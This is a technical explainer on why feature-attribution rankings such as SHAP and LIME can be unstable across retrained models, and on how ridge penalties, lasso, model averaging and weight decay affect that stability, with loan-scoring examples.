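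In an appendix, Caraker and colleagues describe the result as "trivially impossible" to avoid, since one fixed ranking cannot agree with models that rank the features differently. The harder question is when the premise holds, that is, when models disagree about the ranking. They show that this happens when two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Swapping their roles in any model then gives an equally accurate model that ranks them in the opposite order. If the training procedure also treats the two features alike, each order appears half the time.

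Correlation alone does not make the order of two features unstable. In 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs of features, one with a correlation of 0.86. None of the pairs had an unstable order, because the features in each pair differed too much in importance.

The theorem also counts a ranking as unstable if it is ever reversed, however rarely. With 10,000 loans, for example, the debt records would change places in only 0.2% of samples. To estimate how often a ranking reverses, Caraker and colleagues use the same formula as above, Φ(−gap/standard deviation). They compared its predictions with observed rates for 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. The formula was accurate when the gap/standard deviation ratio was above 0.5, but below that it predicted an average reversal rate of 40% when the observed rate was 18%.

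### How unequal the attributions become

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how much more importance a model gives to the leading feature in a correlated group than to the others. In the table, ρ is the correlation within the group.

| Model class | Ratio of importance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 1/(1 − ρ²) | Assumed numbers of splits |
| Lasso | Infinite | Assumes one surviving feature per group |
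| Random forest with T trees | 1 plus a term of order 1/√T | Informal argument |
| Neural network | No general formula | Depends on the architecture |

Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors that remain. The feature the first tree uses absorbs most of the signal the group shares, which leaves less for the others. At ρ = 0.9 the formula gives a ratio of 5.3, but in simulations with the boosting software XGBoost it ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. A random forest trains its trees independently, so the differences between features tend to average out.

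Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The formalisation has 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms, or statements assumed without proof. The impossibility theorem uses none of these axioms and has only the Rashomon property as a premise.

The boosting ratio depends on modelling axioms that specify how many splits each feature receives and make a feature's importance proportional to that number. The Lean proof shows that the ratio follows from these axioms, but not that real boosted trees satisfy them. On breast cancer data, the standard deviation of importance per split was 35% of its mean for trees with a single split and 66% for trees six levels deep. The random forest ratio has no Lean proof.

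### Unstable rankings in 77 datasets

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each, changing only the random seed, and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value on a fixed set of up to 500 rows. For every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value, they counted how many models gave the less common order. They classed a dataset as unstable if at least three of the 20 models (more than 10%) gave the less common order for at least one pair.

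By this standard, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. Datasets with more features have more pairs, and a single unstable pair is enough for a dataset to count as unstable, even if neither feature matters much to the predictions.

The survey doesn't establish 68% as a lower bound. Caraker and colleagues call it a conservative one because a test with 20 models often misses a pair whose true reversal rate is just over 10%, but the test also flags some pairs whose true rate is below 10%. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, so a dataset with 30 such pairs would count as unstable about 90% of the time if the pairs were independent.

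Caraker and colleagues measured the consequences more directly by simulating lending decisions. They generated 10,000 loan applications with five income features, correlated at 0.7, and three unrelated features, then trained 25 XGBoost models. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43% would have received a different main reason for refusal from at least one of the models.

### Where ridge regression fits

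Ridge regression always produces the same model, and so the same ranking, from the same data. Caraker and colleagues list such training methods as an exception, though they do not discuss ridge itself. XGBoost also produces the same model every time when it uses every row and feature for every tree. In their test of that setting, all 50 seeds gave the same ranking.

The exception does not cover new data. Two ridge fits to separate samples of 100 loans can still rank the debt records differently, as the 48% disagreement rate for fresh outcomes shows. Caraker and colleagues fixed the seed and trained 50 XGBoost models on different 80% subsamples of the breast cancer data. Of 435 pairs of features, 45 had unstable orders, compared with 67 when they kept the data fixed and varied the seed.

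The penalty also brings models with the opposite ranking closer to the optimum. Measure the objective as half the average squared error plus (α/2)‖w‖². Making the two debt coefficients equal raises it above its minimum by

¼ × (curvature along the gap) × (gap)²

For the average least-squares fit, this increase is ¼ × 0.01 × 0.4² = 0.0004. With α = 0.1, the curvature is 11 times as large but the gap is one eleventh as large, so the increase is 0.00004. Any model just past the point of equality has the opposite ranking. A lender who considers all models within some tolerance of the minimum would therefore find both rankings at one eleventh of the tolerance needed without the penalty.

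### The lasso

The infinite ratio in the table assumes that the lasso keeps only one feature from each correlated group and sets the other coefficients to zero, but this is not always so. Suppose the lender minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + 20(|w₁| + |w₂|)

for the two debt records. If both least-squares coefficients are above 0.05, the lasso lowers each by 0.05, so 1.2 and 0.8 become 1.15 and 0.75. This happens in about 80% of samples. In the other 20%, the lasso drops one of the records.

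The lasso ranks the two records in the same order as least squares, so the chance of a reversal is again 39%. But the sizes of its attributions are much less stable than those of ridge with λ = 10. In samples where the lasso keeps both records, it leaves the gap between their coefficients unchanged, while ridge divides the gap by 11.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) prove in *Robust Regression and Lasso* that the lasso's worst-case stability is also poor. They show that removing one training example can change its loss by as much as the largest error it could make with half the features, however many examples there are. Their proof uses duplicate features. To illustrate with the debt example, suppose the two records agree exactly on 100 loans and the outcome is always twice the debt. With the penalty above, the lasso coefficients add up to 1.9, but (1.9, 0) and (0, 1.9) fit equally well and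 have the same penalty.

Adding a loan with 0 on the form, 1 from the bureau and an outcome of 0 makes (1.9, 0) the only optimal solution, and it predicts this outcome correctly. Without that loan, the software may return (0, 1.9), which predicts 1.9 for the same loan. One loan can therefore move all the attribution from one record to the other, and adding more ordinary loans would not prevent this.

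Ridge regression has no such tie, because its squared penalty is smallest when the weight is split equally between the two features. With λ = 10, adding the extra loan changes the coefficients from 0.952 each to 0.995 and 0.905. The prediction for that loan changes by only 0.047.

The lasso proof relies on an exact tie and on the software returning the less favourable solution, so it does not contradict the stability that Bayle and colleagues found for single lasso fits on random datasets. *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) extends the worst-case result to sparse algorithms in general. An analyst who wants a short list of features must therefore give up ridge's worst-case guarantee, although that guarantee does not cover rankings.

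### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains M models independently, averages each feature's importance across them, and reports a tie when the evidence does not show which of two features is more important. A lender could then tell an applicant that income and debt were jointly the main reasons, without changing the model that makes the decisions.

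Averaging divides the variance of the gap by M. If the gap averages Δ across models and has standard deviation s, reducing the chance of a reversal to 5% takes about

M = 2.71s²/Δ²

In simulations with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the reversal rate within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%. In the breast cancer data, the order of the least stable pair, two measures of tumour cell size, was still reversed in 30% of comparisons at M = 25. The rate fell to zero at M = 50, but the researchers had only 50 models, so every average presumably used the same models. The formula requires about 120 models for this pair.

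Averaging alone rarely produces ties, because two interchangeable features will almost always have slightly different averages, and chance determines which is higher. The proof that DASH gives them equal importance assumes a balanced set of models, in which each feature leads equally often. In practice, Caraker and colleagues declare a tie when the average gap is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

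The main drawback is computation, since training 25 models takes 25 times as long as training one. Caraker and colleagues also describe a staged version that starts with five models and adds more only for doubtful pairs. They estimate that it would need about 12 models on average. The user also loses the order of features within each tied group, which may matter to someone debugging a particular model.

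Ridge regression on fixed data gives the same model for every seed, so averaging across seeds has no effect. Resampling the same 100 loans does little better, because the average of the resampled fits stays close to the original fit and repeats its error. The models therefore need separate data. In the debt example, the formula gives M = 34, or 3,400 loans in total. A single ridge fit would need the same number of loans to be equally reliable.

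Reporting ties works with a single ridge fit. A lender that knows the noise variance can calculate that the gap at λ = 10 has a standard deviation of 0.129, so it declares a tie unless the gap is larger than 0.25 in either direction. This gives a tie in 94% of samples, the correct order in 5% and the reversed order in 1%. The percentages are the same for any penalty.

An analyst can report which features are interchangeable instead of reporting a tie. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) considers four features in which X₁ nearly duplicates X₂ and X₃ nearly duplicates X₄. It recommends listing all four models that use one feature from each pair, and describing the features within a pair as substitutes. It also compares models by how close the spaces spanned by their features are, because counting shared features can be misleading. A model that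 uses only the form's debt figure shares no features with one that uses only the bureau's, but their predictions have a correlation of 0.99.

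## The ridge penalty inside LIME and Kernel SHAP

A lender that scores loans with boosted trees may still explain its decisions with ridge regression. LIME and Kernel SHAP treat the scoring model as a black box and fit a separate linear model, called a surrogate, to its outputs. A penalty on the surrogate's coefficients changes the explanation but not the scoring model's predictions.

### How LIME fits its surrogate

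Given the scoring model f, perturbed inputs zᵢ for one applicant, and weights πᵢ that fall with distance from the applicant, LIME minimises

Σπᵢ(f(zᵢ) − b − w·zᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where b is the intercept. With inputs and outputs measured from their weighted averages, the solution is

ŵ = (ZᵀΠZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀΠf

Z has one row per perturbed input, Π is the diagonal matrix of weights, and f is the vector of the model's outputs. This is the usual ridge formula with each row weighted by its diagonal entry in Π.

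According to its official documentation, LIME uses ridge regression as its default surrogate and draws 5,000 samples by default for tabular data. The default kernel width, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance, is 0.75√d for d features. The software also sorts continuous features into quartiles by default, so that each becomes a yes-or-no value for whether a sample falls in the applicant's quartile. TensorWatch's *explain_instance_with_data()*, a copy of LIME's fitting code in a Microsoft debugging tool, sets the penalty to 1. That code calls scikit-learn's *Ridge*, where the penalty is named alpha. Alpha corresponds to λ here because it multiplies ‖w‖², which is added to the total squared error. *LocalModel*, a similar method for R, instead uses an L1 penalty to make its explanations sparse.

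### Sampling noise and retraining

LIME's coefficients can change because it draws new samples or because the lender retrains the scoring model. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, includes both in its definition of instability, but many tests cover only sampling. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), for example, repeats each explanation ten times with new samples and measures how much the coefficients vary. Such a test keeps the model fixed, so a high stability score doesn't show whether the coefficients would stay similar after retraining.

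With one feature, the coefficient is

ŵ = (βS + E)/(S + λ)

where S = Σπᵢ(zᵢ − z̄)² is the weighted spread of the samples around their weighted mean z̄, β is the slope of the best local line, and E comes from the model's departures from that line at the sampled points. A new sample changes E, and a larger λ reduces the effect of that change. But the penalty reduces the slope by the same factor, so the noise stays just as large relative to the slope.

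Retraining changes the model's outputs from f to f + g. The solution ŵ is linear in those outputs, so if the samples stay the same, the coefficients change by exactly the explanation that LIME would produce for g. The penalty can't shrink this change without also shrinking the explanation of f.

The two records of the same debt show why this is a poor substitute for a penalty on the scoring model. Suppose the lender fits that model by least squares and explains it with LIME, leaving the features continuous. LIME samples each feature separately, so the two records are nearly uncorrelated in its samples, and the surrogate recovers the model's coefficients almost exactly. Those coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.71 across retrainings. The table compares two ways of reducing this standard deviation to 0.08.

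| Method | Average coefficients | Standard deviation of each |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.20, 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Ridge in the scoring model, λ = 10 | 0.97, 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Ridge in LIME, strong enough to match | 0.14, 0.09 | 0.08 |

Ridge in the scoring model mainly shrinks the poorly measured difference between the records. LIME's penalty shrinks their sum and difference equally, because its samples vary equally in both directions.

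### Narrow kernels

In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) argue that the ridge penalty harms LIME. They write that ridge regression helps when outcomes are noisy, but LIME's outcomes are the model's own predictions, which contain no noise. With a narrow kernel, almost every sample has a tiny weight, so the penalty dominates the objective and the coefficients collapse towards zero.

Suppose the weights add up to 0.1 and the weighted variance of the feature is 1. Then S = 0.1, and a penalty of 1 leaves 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, of the slope, so a true slope of 2 becomes 0.18. In practice, a narrow kernel also reduces the weighted variance. If the feature's weighted standard deviation is 0.3, S is 0.009 and less than 1% of the slope remains.

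Visani and colleagues illustrated this with a single feature. They took 20 points from the curve x·sin(x) + 10, fitted a fifth-degree polynomial as the black box, and explained it at one point with λ = 0 and with λ = 1. The penalty severely distorted the local line, particularly for small kernel widths. The R² values, which measure how closely the line follows the model, confirmed this.

Whether this happens in ordinary use depends on the kernel width. LIME's software gives a sample at distance r the weight exp(−r²/(2s²)), where s is the kernel width. The next table assumes 5,000 samples, ten standardised continuous features, and an applicant who is average on all of them. The totals leave out the applicant's own row, which always has weight 1, because it lies at the centre of the samples and adds nothing to S.

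| Kernel width s | Average total weight | Share of each coefficient left at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 2,206 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 156 | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

At the default width the penalty has almost no effect, even with the default quartile coding, where about 99.8% of the slope remains. The objection from Visani and colleagues therefore applies to analysts who narrow the kernel to get a more local explanation. With one feature, the width has to fall to about 0.06 before the penalty halves the slope. With more features this happens at a larger width, because fewer samples are close to the applicant on all of them.

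The penalty can even create sampling noise. If the scoring model is linear, unpenalised LIME returns the model's exact coefficients from any sufficiently varied sample. The lender's first model has coefficients of 0.50 on debt and 0.40 on credit use. With a narrow kernel, one sample might give an S of 0.05 for debt and 0.15 for credit use. If the features are uncorrelated in the weighted sample, a penalty of 1 then gives 0.024 for debt and 0.052 for credit use, which reverses their order. Another sample could give different values of S and restore the original order.

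A simple remedy is to set the penalty in proportion to the total weight. Small weights alone then no longer shrink the coefficients to near zero, although a narrow kernel still increases the shrinkage by reducing the variance of the samples.

### The case for a penalty

A surrogate can be unstable even when the outcomes contain no noise. The output of a model built from trees is flat between splits and jumps at them. Suppose two samples carry nearly all the weight, with weight 1 each, and lie 0.01 apart on either side of a jump of 0.3. Without a penalty the slope is 30, and a slightly different pair of samples might give 0. With λ = 1 the slope is 0.0015. The penalty prevents the extreme value, but neither slope describes the model well, and more samples near the applicant would help more than either setting.

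As in ordinary regression, a ridge penalty gives a unique solution when there are fewer samples than features. Correlated features are a weaker reason to use a penalty in LIME than in ordinary regression. As *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out, LIME's usual sampling ignores the dependencies between features, so correlation in the training data does not carry over to the surrogate's data. The correlation can return if an analyst changes the sampler to produce realistic inputs, and a penalty would then stabilise the surrogate as it does a linear model.

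Uncertain measurements are another reason to use a penalty. In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) added one to LIME that is larger for features with larger measurement errors. In their wine-quality example, an uncertainty of ±1.0% in alcohol content reduced alcohol's attribution from +2.5 to +1.3 and moved some of the credit to other features. In a user study, suppressing attributions this way improved participants' trust and their decisions.

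LIME's uniform penalty has the same effect as equal measurement error in every feature. Adding independent errors of variance τ² to the surrogate's inputs raises its expected squared error by τ²‖w‖² times the total weight. A penalty of 1 therefore matches an error standard deviation of 0.02 when the total weight is 2,206, but 3.2 when it is 0.1, which is about three times the normal variation between applicants.

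### Reducing LIME's sampling noise without shrinkage

Visani and colleagues recommend removing the penalty and tuning the kernel width instead. A wider kernel gives the samples more spread, which makes repeated runs more consistent, but the line follows the model less closely near the applicant. Their method, OptiLIME, searches for the widest kernel that still reaches a chosen R².

They tested it on a model of death risk fitted to health records from 14,407 people, with a target R² of 0.9. One of the two people whose predictions they explained needed a narrower kernel to reach the target, which made that person's explanation less stable. The searches took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop. Widening the kernel also has a drawback, because the explanation gradually becomes an average over many kinds of applicants.

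Analysts can also choose the samples more carefully. *Green LIME* (2025) replaces purely random sampling with designed experiments, which are intended to provide more information from each run of the scoring model. This can reduce sampling noise without shrinking the coefficients towards zero.

Bayesian versions of LIME keep the penalty but also report uncertainty. With a normal prior centred on zero, the posterior mean is the ridge solution, and λ equals the noise variance divided by the prior variance. The Python package VisuaLIME implements one such method, BayLIME, as Bayesian ridge regression with a fixed prior parameter. A prior centred on some other value m changes the penalty to λ‖w − m‖², so the coefficients shrink towards m. In the one-feature example with S = 0.1 and λ = 1, the prior would get 91% of the weight in the explanation. The explanation would be very stable under retraining,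 but mostly because the new model would have little effect on it.

*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) introduces EAGLE, a Bayesian surrogate that selects the perturbed inputs expected to be most informative. Its 90% credible intervals were narrower than those of BayLIME and a similar method, BayesLIME, for randomly chosen cases from the German Credit and Adult Income datasets. These intervals describe uncertainty about the surrogate for the current model, so next year's model can have coefficients well outside them.

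### Kernel SHAP and the equal split

Kernel SHAP fits its regression to subsets of features. As before, v(A) is the model's average output when only the features in subset A keep the applicant's values. The prediction gap G is the model's output for the applicant minus its average output on the background sample. Kernel SHAP minimises

Σ ω(A)(v(A) − v(∅) − Σφᵢ)²

where the inner sum covers the features in A, subject to the constraint that all d attributions add up to G. The weight is

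ω(A) = (d − 1)/(N·|A|(d − |A|))

where |A| is the number of features in A and N is the number of subsets of that size. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that this weight is infinite for the empty and full subsets, which is why they enter as exact constraints. The package *shapr* (2025) approximates them with a large finite weight, such as one million.

Now add a penalty λΣφᵢ². Write each attribution as φᵢ = G/d + uᵢ, so that the deviations uᵢ from an equal split add up to zero. Then

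Σφᵢ² = G²/d + Σuᵢ²

The constraint fixes G²/d, so the penalty acts only on the deviations. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, use the same separation and show that, over all subsets, the regression has curvature c = (d − 1)/d in every direction that leaves the sum unchanged. The penalised attribution is therefore

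G/d + k(φᵢ − G/d), with k = c/(c + λ)

A larger penalty brings every attribution closer to an equal share of the prediction gap. Suppose the lender's first model also receives a third feature that it ignores. The attributions for the applicant change as follows:

| Deviation kept (k) | Debt | Credit use | Ignored feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
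| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 (limit) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The attributions sum to 0.90 in every row, so checking their total would not reveal the distortion. But any penalty gives credit to a feature with no effect on the model, which breaks one of the defining rules of Shapley values.

In the limit of an infinite penalty, retraining changes an attribution only by its share of the change in the prediction gap. The explanation is as stable as the predictions, but it contains no information about which features matter. At any finite penalty, the regression over all subsets multiplies every difference between two attributions by k, which keeps the features in the same order. The penalty therefore can't prevent retraining from swapping the top two features.

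### Sampling only some subsets

With many features, Kernel SHAP cannot evaluate every subset. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes the usual approach, which draws a subset size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(d − s)), where d is the number of features, and then picks a random subset of that size. This adds sampling noise, which a penalty can reduce.

If the penalty multiplies every deviation by k, the total mean squared error is approximately

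k²V + (1 − k)²D

where V is the total sampling variance and D is the sum of the squared true deviations. The best value is k = D/(D + V). In the three-feature example D = 0.14. If V is also 0.14, the best penalty halves the error, but if V is 0.014, it reduces the error by only 9%. Evaluating ten times as many subsets would cut the variance by about 90% without any bias, so a penalty is most useful when each run of the model is expensive.

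A penalty also makes the problem solvable when there are too few subsets to determine every attribution. It divides an effect equally between features when the subsets don't determine how to divide it. For example, if every sampled subset either includes both of two features or leaves both out, they get identical attributions, however different their true effects are.

Liu and colleagues use a ridge penalty for this purpose and keep it at about the size of c while the number of sampled subsets m grows. Their objective sums the errors over all m subsets, so with m = 1,000 the penalty removes only about 0.1% of each deviation. They prove that the main term in the estimation error does not depend on the penalty. The penalty makes the calculation well defined but doesn't noticeably stabilise the explanation once there are enough subsets.

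EASE uses a ridge penalty without pulling the final attributions towards an equal split. It fits a penalised surrogate h to the subset outputs v and calculates the Shapley values of h directly. It then uses separate samples to estimate the Shapley values of the remainder, v − h, and adds the two results. If the penalty distorts h, the remainder contains the opposite distortion, so the errors cancel on average. EASE also chooses which subset sizes to sample more often. In the experiments in its original paper, it had a lower mean squared error than existing estimators for the same number of model evaluations.

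The SHAP library's current documentation for Kernel SHAP lists no L2 penalty. For a model with d features, the software evaluates 2d + 2,048 subsets by default, which covers every subset when the model has up to 11 features. With a fixed background sample, such models have no sampling noise for a penalty to reduce. The software uses an L1 method to select features, and since version 0.47.0 it keeps ten by default. In a model with 30 features, at least 20 therefore get an attribution of exactly zero. A small change in the samples or the model can move a feature ranked near tenth into or out of the explanation.

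## Neural networks trained with weight decay

A ridge penalty inside LIME or Kernel SHAP does little to stabilise an explanation when the scoring model changes. If that model is a neural network, the lender can penalise the network's weights instead. Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. With an L2 penalty in the loss, each step also shrinks every weight by a small fixed percentage, hence the name weight decay.

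Adding an L2 penalty to the loss is equivalent to shrinking the weights at each step only for plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its size, so a penalty in the loss shrinks weights with large gradients less than others. *Adaptive L2 Regularization in Person Re-Identification* (2020) describes how later work separated the shrinking from the gradient step. Networks trained that way no longer minimise the penalised loss exactly, so theories that assume they do may not hold for them.

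In a linear model the input gradient is the coefficient vector, but a network's gradient depends on its weights in a more complicated way. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-step theory that connects weight decay to the stability of gradients, and tests it on tabular data.

### From a shift in the data to a shift in the gradient

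Suppose a lender trains a network on one dataset, which gives weights θ₁, and then continues training on a slightly different dataset, which gives θ₂. This continued training is known as fine-tuning. Meyer and colleagues add γ‖θ‖² to the average loss, so their γ is half of α. They measure the distance d between the datasets by pairing each old example with a new one so that the distances within pairs are as small as possible. Their bound on the change in weights is

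‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(Ld/γ) + C

where L is the most that the loss at θ₁ can change per unit of change in an example.

The proof uses the loss at θ₁ to bound its distance r from the new minimum. Replacing the old data with the new raises the loss at θ₁ by at most Ld, where d is the average distance within pairs. If the lowest achievable loss is the same on both datasets, the loss at θ₁ is therefore at most Ld above the lowest loss on the new data. The penalty is supposed to give the loss surface an upward curvature of at least 2γ in every direction, so that the loss at distance r from the minimum is at least γr² above the lowest loss. So γr² ≤ Ld, and r is at most √(Ld/γ). The term C covers any difference Δ between the two lowest losses. It equals √(Δ/γ), so it also grows as the penalty shrinks, although Meyer and colleagues call it a small constant.

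For convex models, the one-example shift bound is inversely proportional to the penalty. For neural networks trained with weight decay, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the penalty, so ten times as much weight decay lowers it by a factor of only about 3.2.

The next step bounds the change in the input gradient, averaged over inputs, by

S · ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖

where S is the average rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along the straight line from θ₁ to θ₂. For a network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and standard normal inputs, Meyer and colleagues derive

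S ≤ ‖θ‖ + βφ(θ)

Here β is the greatest curvature of the activation function. The path norm φ(θ) is computed by multiplying the two weights along each route from an input through a hidden unit to the output, squaring these products, adding them up, and taking the square root.

A network with a single hidden unit shows where the two terms come from. Its output is f(x) = aσ(b·x), where σ is the activation function, and its gradient is aσ′(b·x)b. Changing a or b changes this gradient directly, at a rate that depends on the size of the other weights. Changing b also moves the input to a different point on the activation curve, which changes the slope σ′ at a rate of at most β. Smaller weights reduce both effects. In this theory, weight decay therefore both reduces the change in the weights and makes the gradient less sensitive to that change.

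### Where the assumptions fail

The theory assumes that the loss is quadratic near its minimum and that training always finds a unique minimum. A quadratic approximation is reasonable if fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly. It is much less reasonable if the lender retrains from scratch, because the two sets of weights can end up far apart.

The solution is not unique in any network with more than one hidden unit per layer. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the weight vector but not the function or the penalty. A network with five hidden layers of 50 units has more than 10³²² such arrangements. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with very different weights, so a large change in the weights need not mean a large change in the explanation.

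The bound on S applies to networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. Practical networks are usually deeper and often use ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, so β and the bound are both infinite. A tiny change in the weights can switch a hidden unit on or off for an applicant and abruptly change that applicant's gradient.

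The proof of the first step also has a gap. The penalty contributes curvature of 2γ, but the data can contribute negative curvature. Meyer and colleagues argue in their supplement that this can't happen at the best solution, but optimality only guarantees that the total curvature is not negative. One counterexample is a network with two weights and output abx, trained on a single example with x = 1 and y = 0.018, with half the squared error as the loss and γ = 0.01. The penalised loss is lowest at a = b = 0. Its curvature there, in the direction where a and b increase equally, is 0.02 − 0.018 = 0.002, a tenth of what the proof requires.

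Meyer and colleagues present the bounds as sufficient conditions and as a guide to which training choices should help, not as numerical estimates. For example, the bound is infinite at γ = 0, but real networks change by a finite amount. Experiments are needed to show whether weight decay works.

### Tests on health, credit and income data

Meyer and colleagues used three classification datasets. The World Health Organization (WHO) dataset has 2,928 records with 18 features, and the task is to predict whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median. HELOC has 9,871 loan applications with 23 features. Adult has 32,561 people with six features, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

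The networks had five layers of 50 units and used ReLU by default. For WHO, the researchers first trained on data from before 2012 and then on the full dataset, which gives a realistic shift over time. For HELOC and Adult, they added random noise to every training example. They ran ten trials of each experiment, and in each noise trial they compared one original network with ten trained on different noisy copies of the data.

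They also compared fine-tuning with retraining from scratch. When retraining, they gave the original and new networks the same random starting weights, so the results exclude the instability that different starting weights would add. The table shows the average changes on WHO.

| Weight decay γ | Weights, fine-tuning | Gradient, fine-tuning | Weights, retraining | Gradient, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
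| 0 | 1.69 | 0.201 | 3.97 | 0.295 |
| 0.001 | 1.53 | 0.122 | 3.50 | 0.150 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 1.79 | 0.003 |

With retraining, the strongest weight decay reduced the average change in the gradient about a hundredfold. Test accuracy stayed between 92.5% and 93.9%. The weights also moved less, but raising γ from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced their movement by a factor of only 1.6 with fine-tuning and 2.0 with retraining, rather than the 3.2 expected from the square-root formula.

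Meyer and colleagues also recorded how often the same five features had the largest attributions in both networks, in any order and with the same signs. The next table gives the results at γ = 0.001 with retraining from scratch.

| Explanation method | WHO | HELOC | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3% | 1% | 38% |
| SmoothGrad | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| LIME | 6% | 7% | 84% |
| Kernel SHAP | 5% | 9% | 32% |

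Adult has only six features, so there are few possible top fives. On the other two datasets, the plain gradient's signed top five almost never stayed the same. The test is strict, since a single replacement or change of sign counts as a failure. On average, 61% of the top five features on WHO and 55% on HELOC appeared in both explanations with the same sign. LIME and Kernel SHAP also draw random samples, so some of their instability may come from this sampling and not from the new network.

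### How much of the improvement is shrinkage

Like a ridge penalty, weight decay can bring explanations closer together just by making them smaller. Shrinking a network's output score towards zero by a constant factor doesn't change any yes-or-no classification if the threshold is zero, so steady accuracy doesn't rule this out. Meyer and colleagues' supplement lists agreement scores for WHO at each level of weight decay. The scores at γ = 0.001 match those for the top three features, and the next table shows them alongside the distances. The table includes networks with softplus, a rounded version of ReLU that bends more gently when its parameter β is smaller.

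| Network | Average change in gradient | Same signed top three |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, γ = 0 | 0.295 | 19% |
| ReLU, γ = 0.001 | 0.150 | 18% |
| ReLU, γ = 0.01 | 0.003 | 30% |
| Softplus β = 10, γ = 0.001 | 0.102 | 29% |
| Softplus β = 5, γ = 0.001 | 0.076 | 39% |

Increasing γ from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced the distance fiftyfold and raised agreement from 18% to 30%. Switching from ReLU to softplus with β = 5 only halved the distance, yet agreement rose to 39%.

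If the gradients had kept their length, a hundredfold fall in distance would have meant relative changes of probably about 1%. For 18 attributions drawn independently from a normal distribution, a 1% change leaves the signed top three intact about 97% of the time, but the observed figure was 30%. The gradients must therefore have become much smaller, at least for the inputs that dominate the average distance.

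A rough calculation suggests that shrinkage could explain nearly all of the fall. Suppose weight decay only multiplied every weight in both networks by the same factor c. The change in the weights would also be multiplied by c. In a ReLU network without bias terms, each layer of weights scales the gradient by c, so the change in the gradient would be multiplied by c⁵ or c⁶, depending on whether the five layers include the output layer.

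| Increase in γ on WHO | Change in weights multiplied by | Predicted factor for gradient change | Measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.001, fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0.55–0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.001 to 0.01, fine-tuning | 0.62 | 0.06–0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0 to 0.001, retraining | 0.88 | 0.47–0.53 | 0.51 |
| 0.001 to 0.01, retraining | 0.51 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.02 |

The prediction fits all four cases, but the networks clearly differed in more than scale, because agreement on the top features rose and uniform scaling would have left those features unchanged. The share of cases in which every top-three feature kept its sign also rose, from 80% without weight decay to 95% at γ = 0.01. But most of the hundredfold improvement probably has no bearing on whether the reasons given to a loan applicant will stay the same. Reporting the change relative to the gradient's length would show how much of the improvement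 does.

The benefit also depends on the explanation method. When γ rose from 0 to 0.01, the stability of the signed top three rose from 19% to 29% for SHAP and from 27% to 32% for LIME, but stayed at 91% for SmoothGrad. In the supplement's tests of boosted trees on HELOC, a larger value of XGBoost's built-in L2 penalty made SHAP explanations more stable but had no consistent effect on LIME.

Meyer and colleagues advise using softplus with the smallest practical β, applying the largest weight decay that doesn't reduce accuracy, and fine-tuning instead of retraining. Their ranking results support the advice on softplus at least as strongly as the advice on weight decay.

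### Small weights do not determine a stable function

Weight decay has a different effect from ridge regression because it penalises the separate layers whose product defines a network's function, whereas ridge regression penalises the coefficients of a linear function directly.

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged. Incoming and outgoing weights of 10 and 0.1 therefore compute the same function as weights of 1 and 1, although the squares of the first pair sum to 100.01 and those of the second sum to 2. Without a penalty, both pairs are equally good solutions. Weight decay favours the balanced pair, which removes this source of ambiguity but doesn't make the function itself any more stable.

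Balancing the layers has another consequence. Take the lender's two records of the same debt and give each its own pair of weights, so that its coefficient is a product, wᵢ = aᵢbᵢ. For a given product, a² + b² is smallest when a and b have the same size, and it then equals 2|ab|. A total penalty of λ = 10 on the four weights is therefore equivalent to adding

20(|w₁| + |w₂|)

to the squared error. This is exactly the lasso penalty from the earlier example, so the sizes of the two attributions are much less stable than with an ordinary ridge penalty of the same strength.

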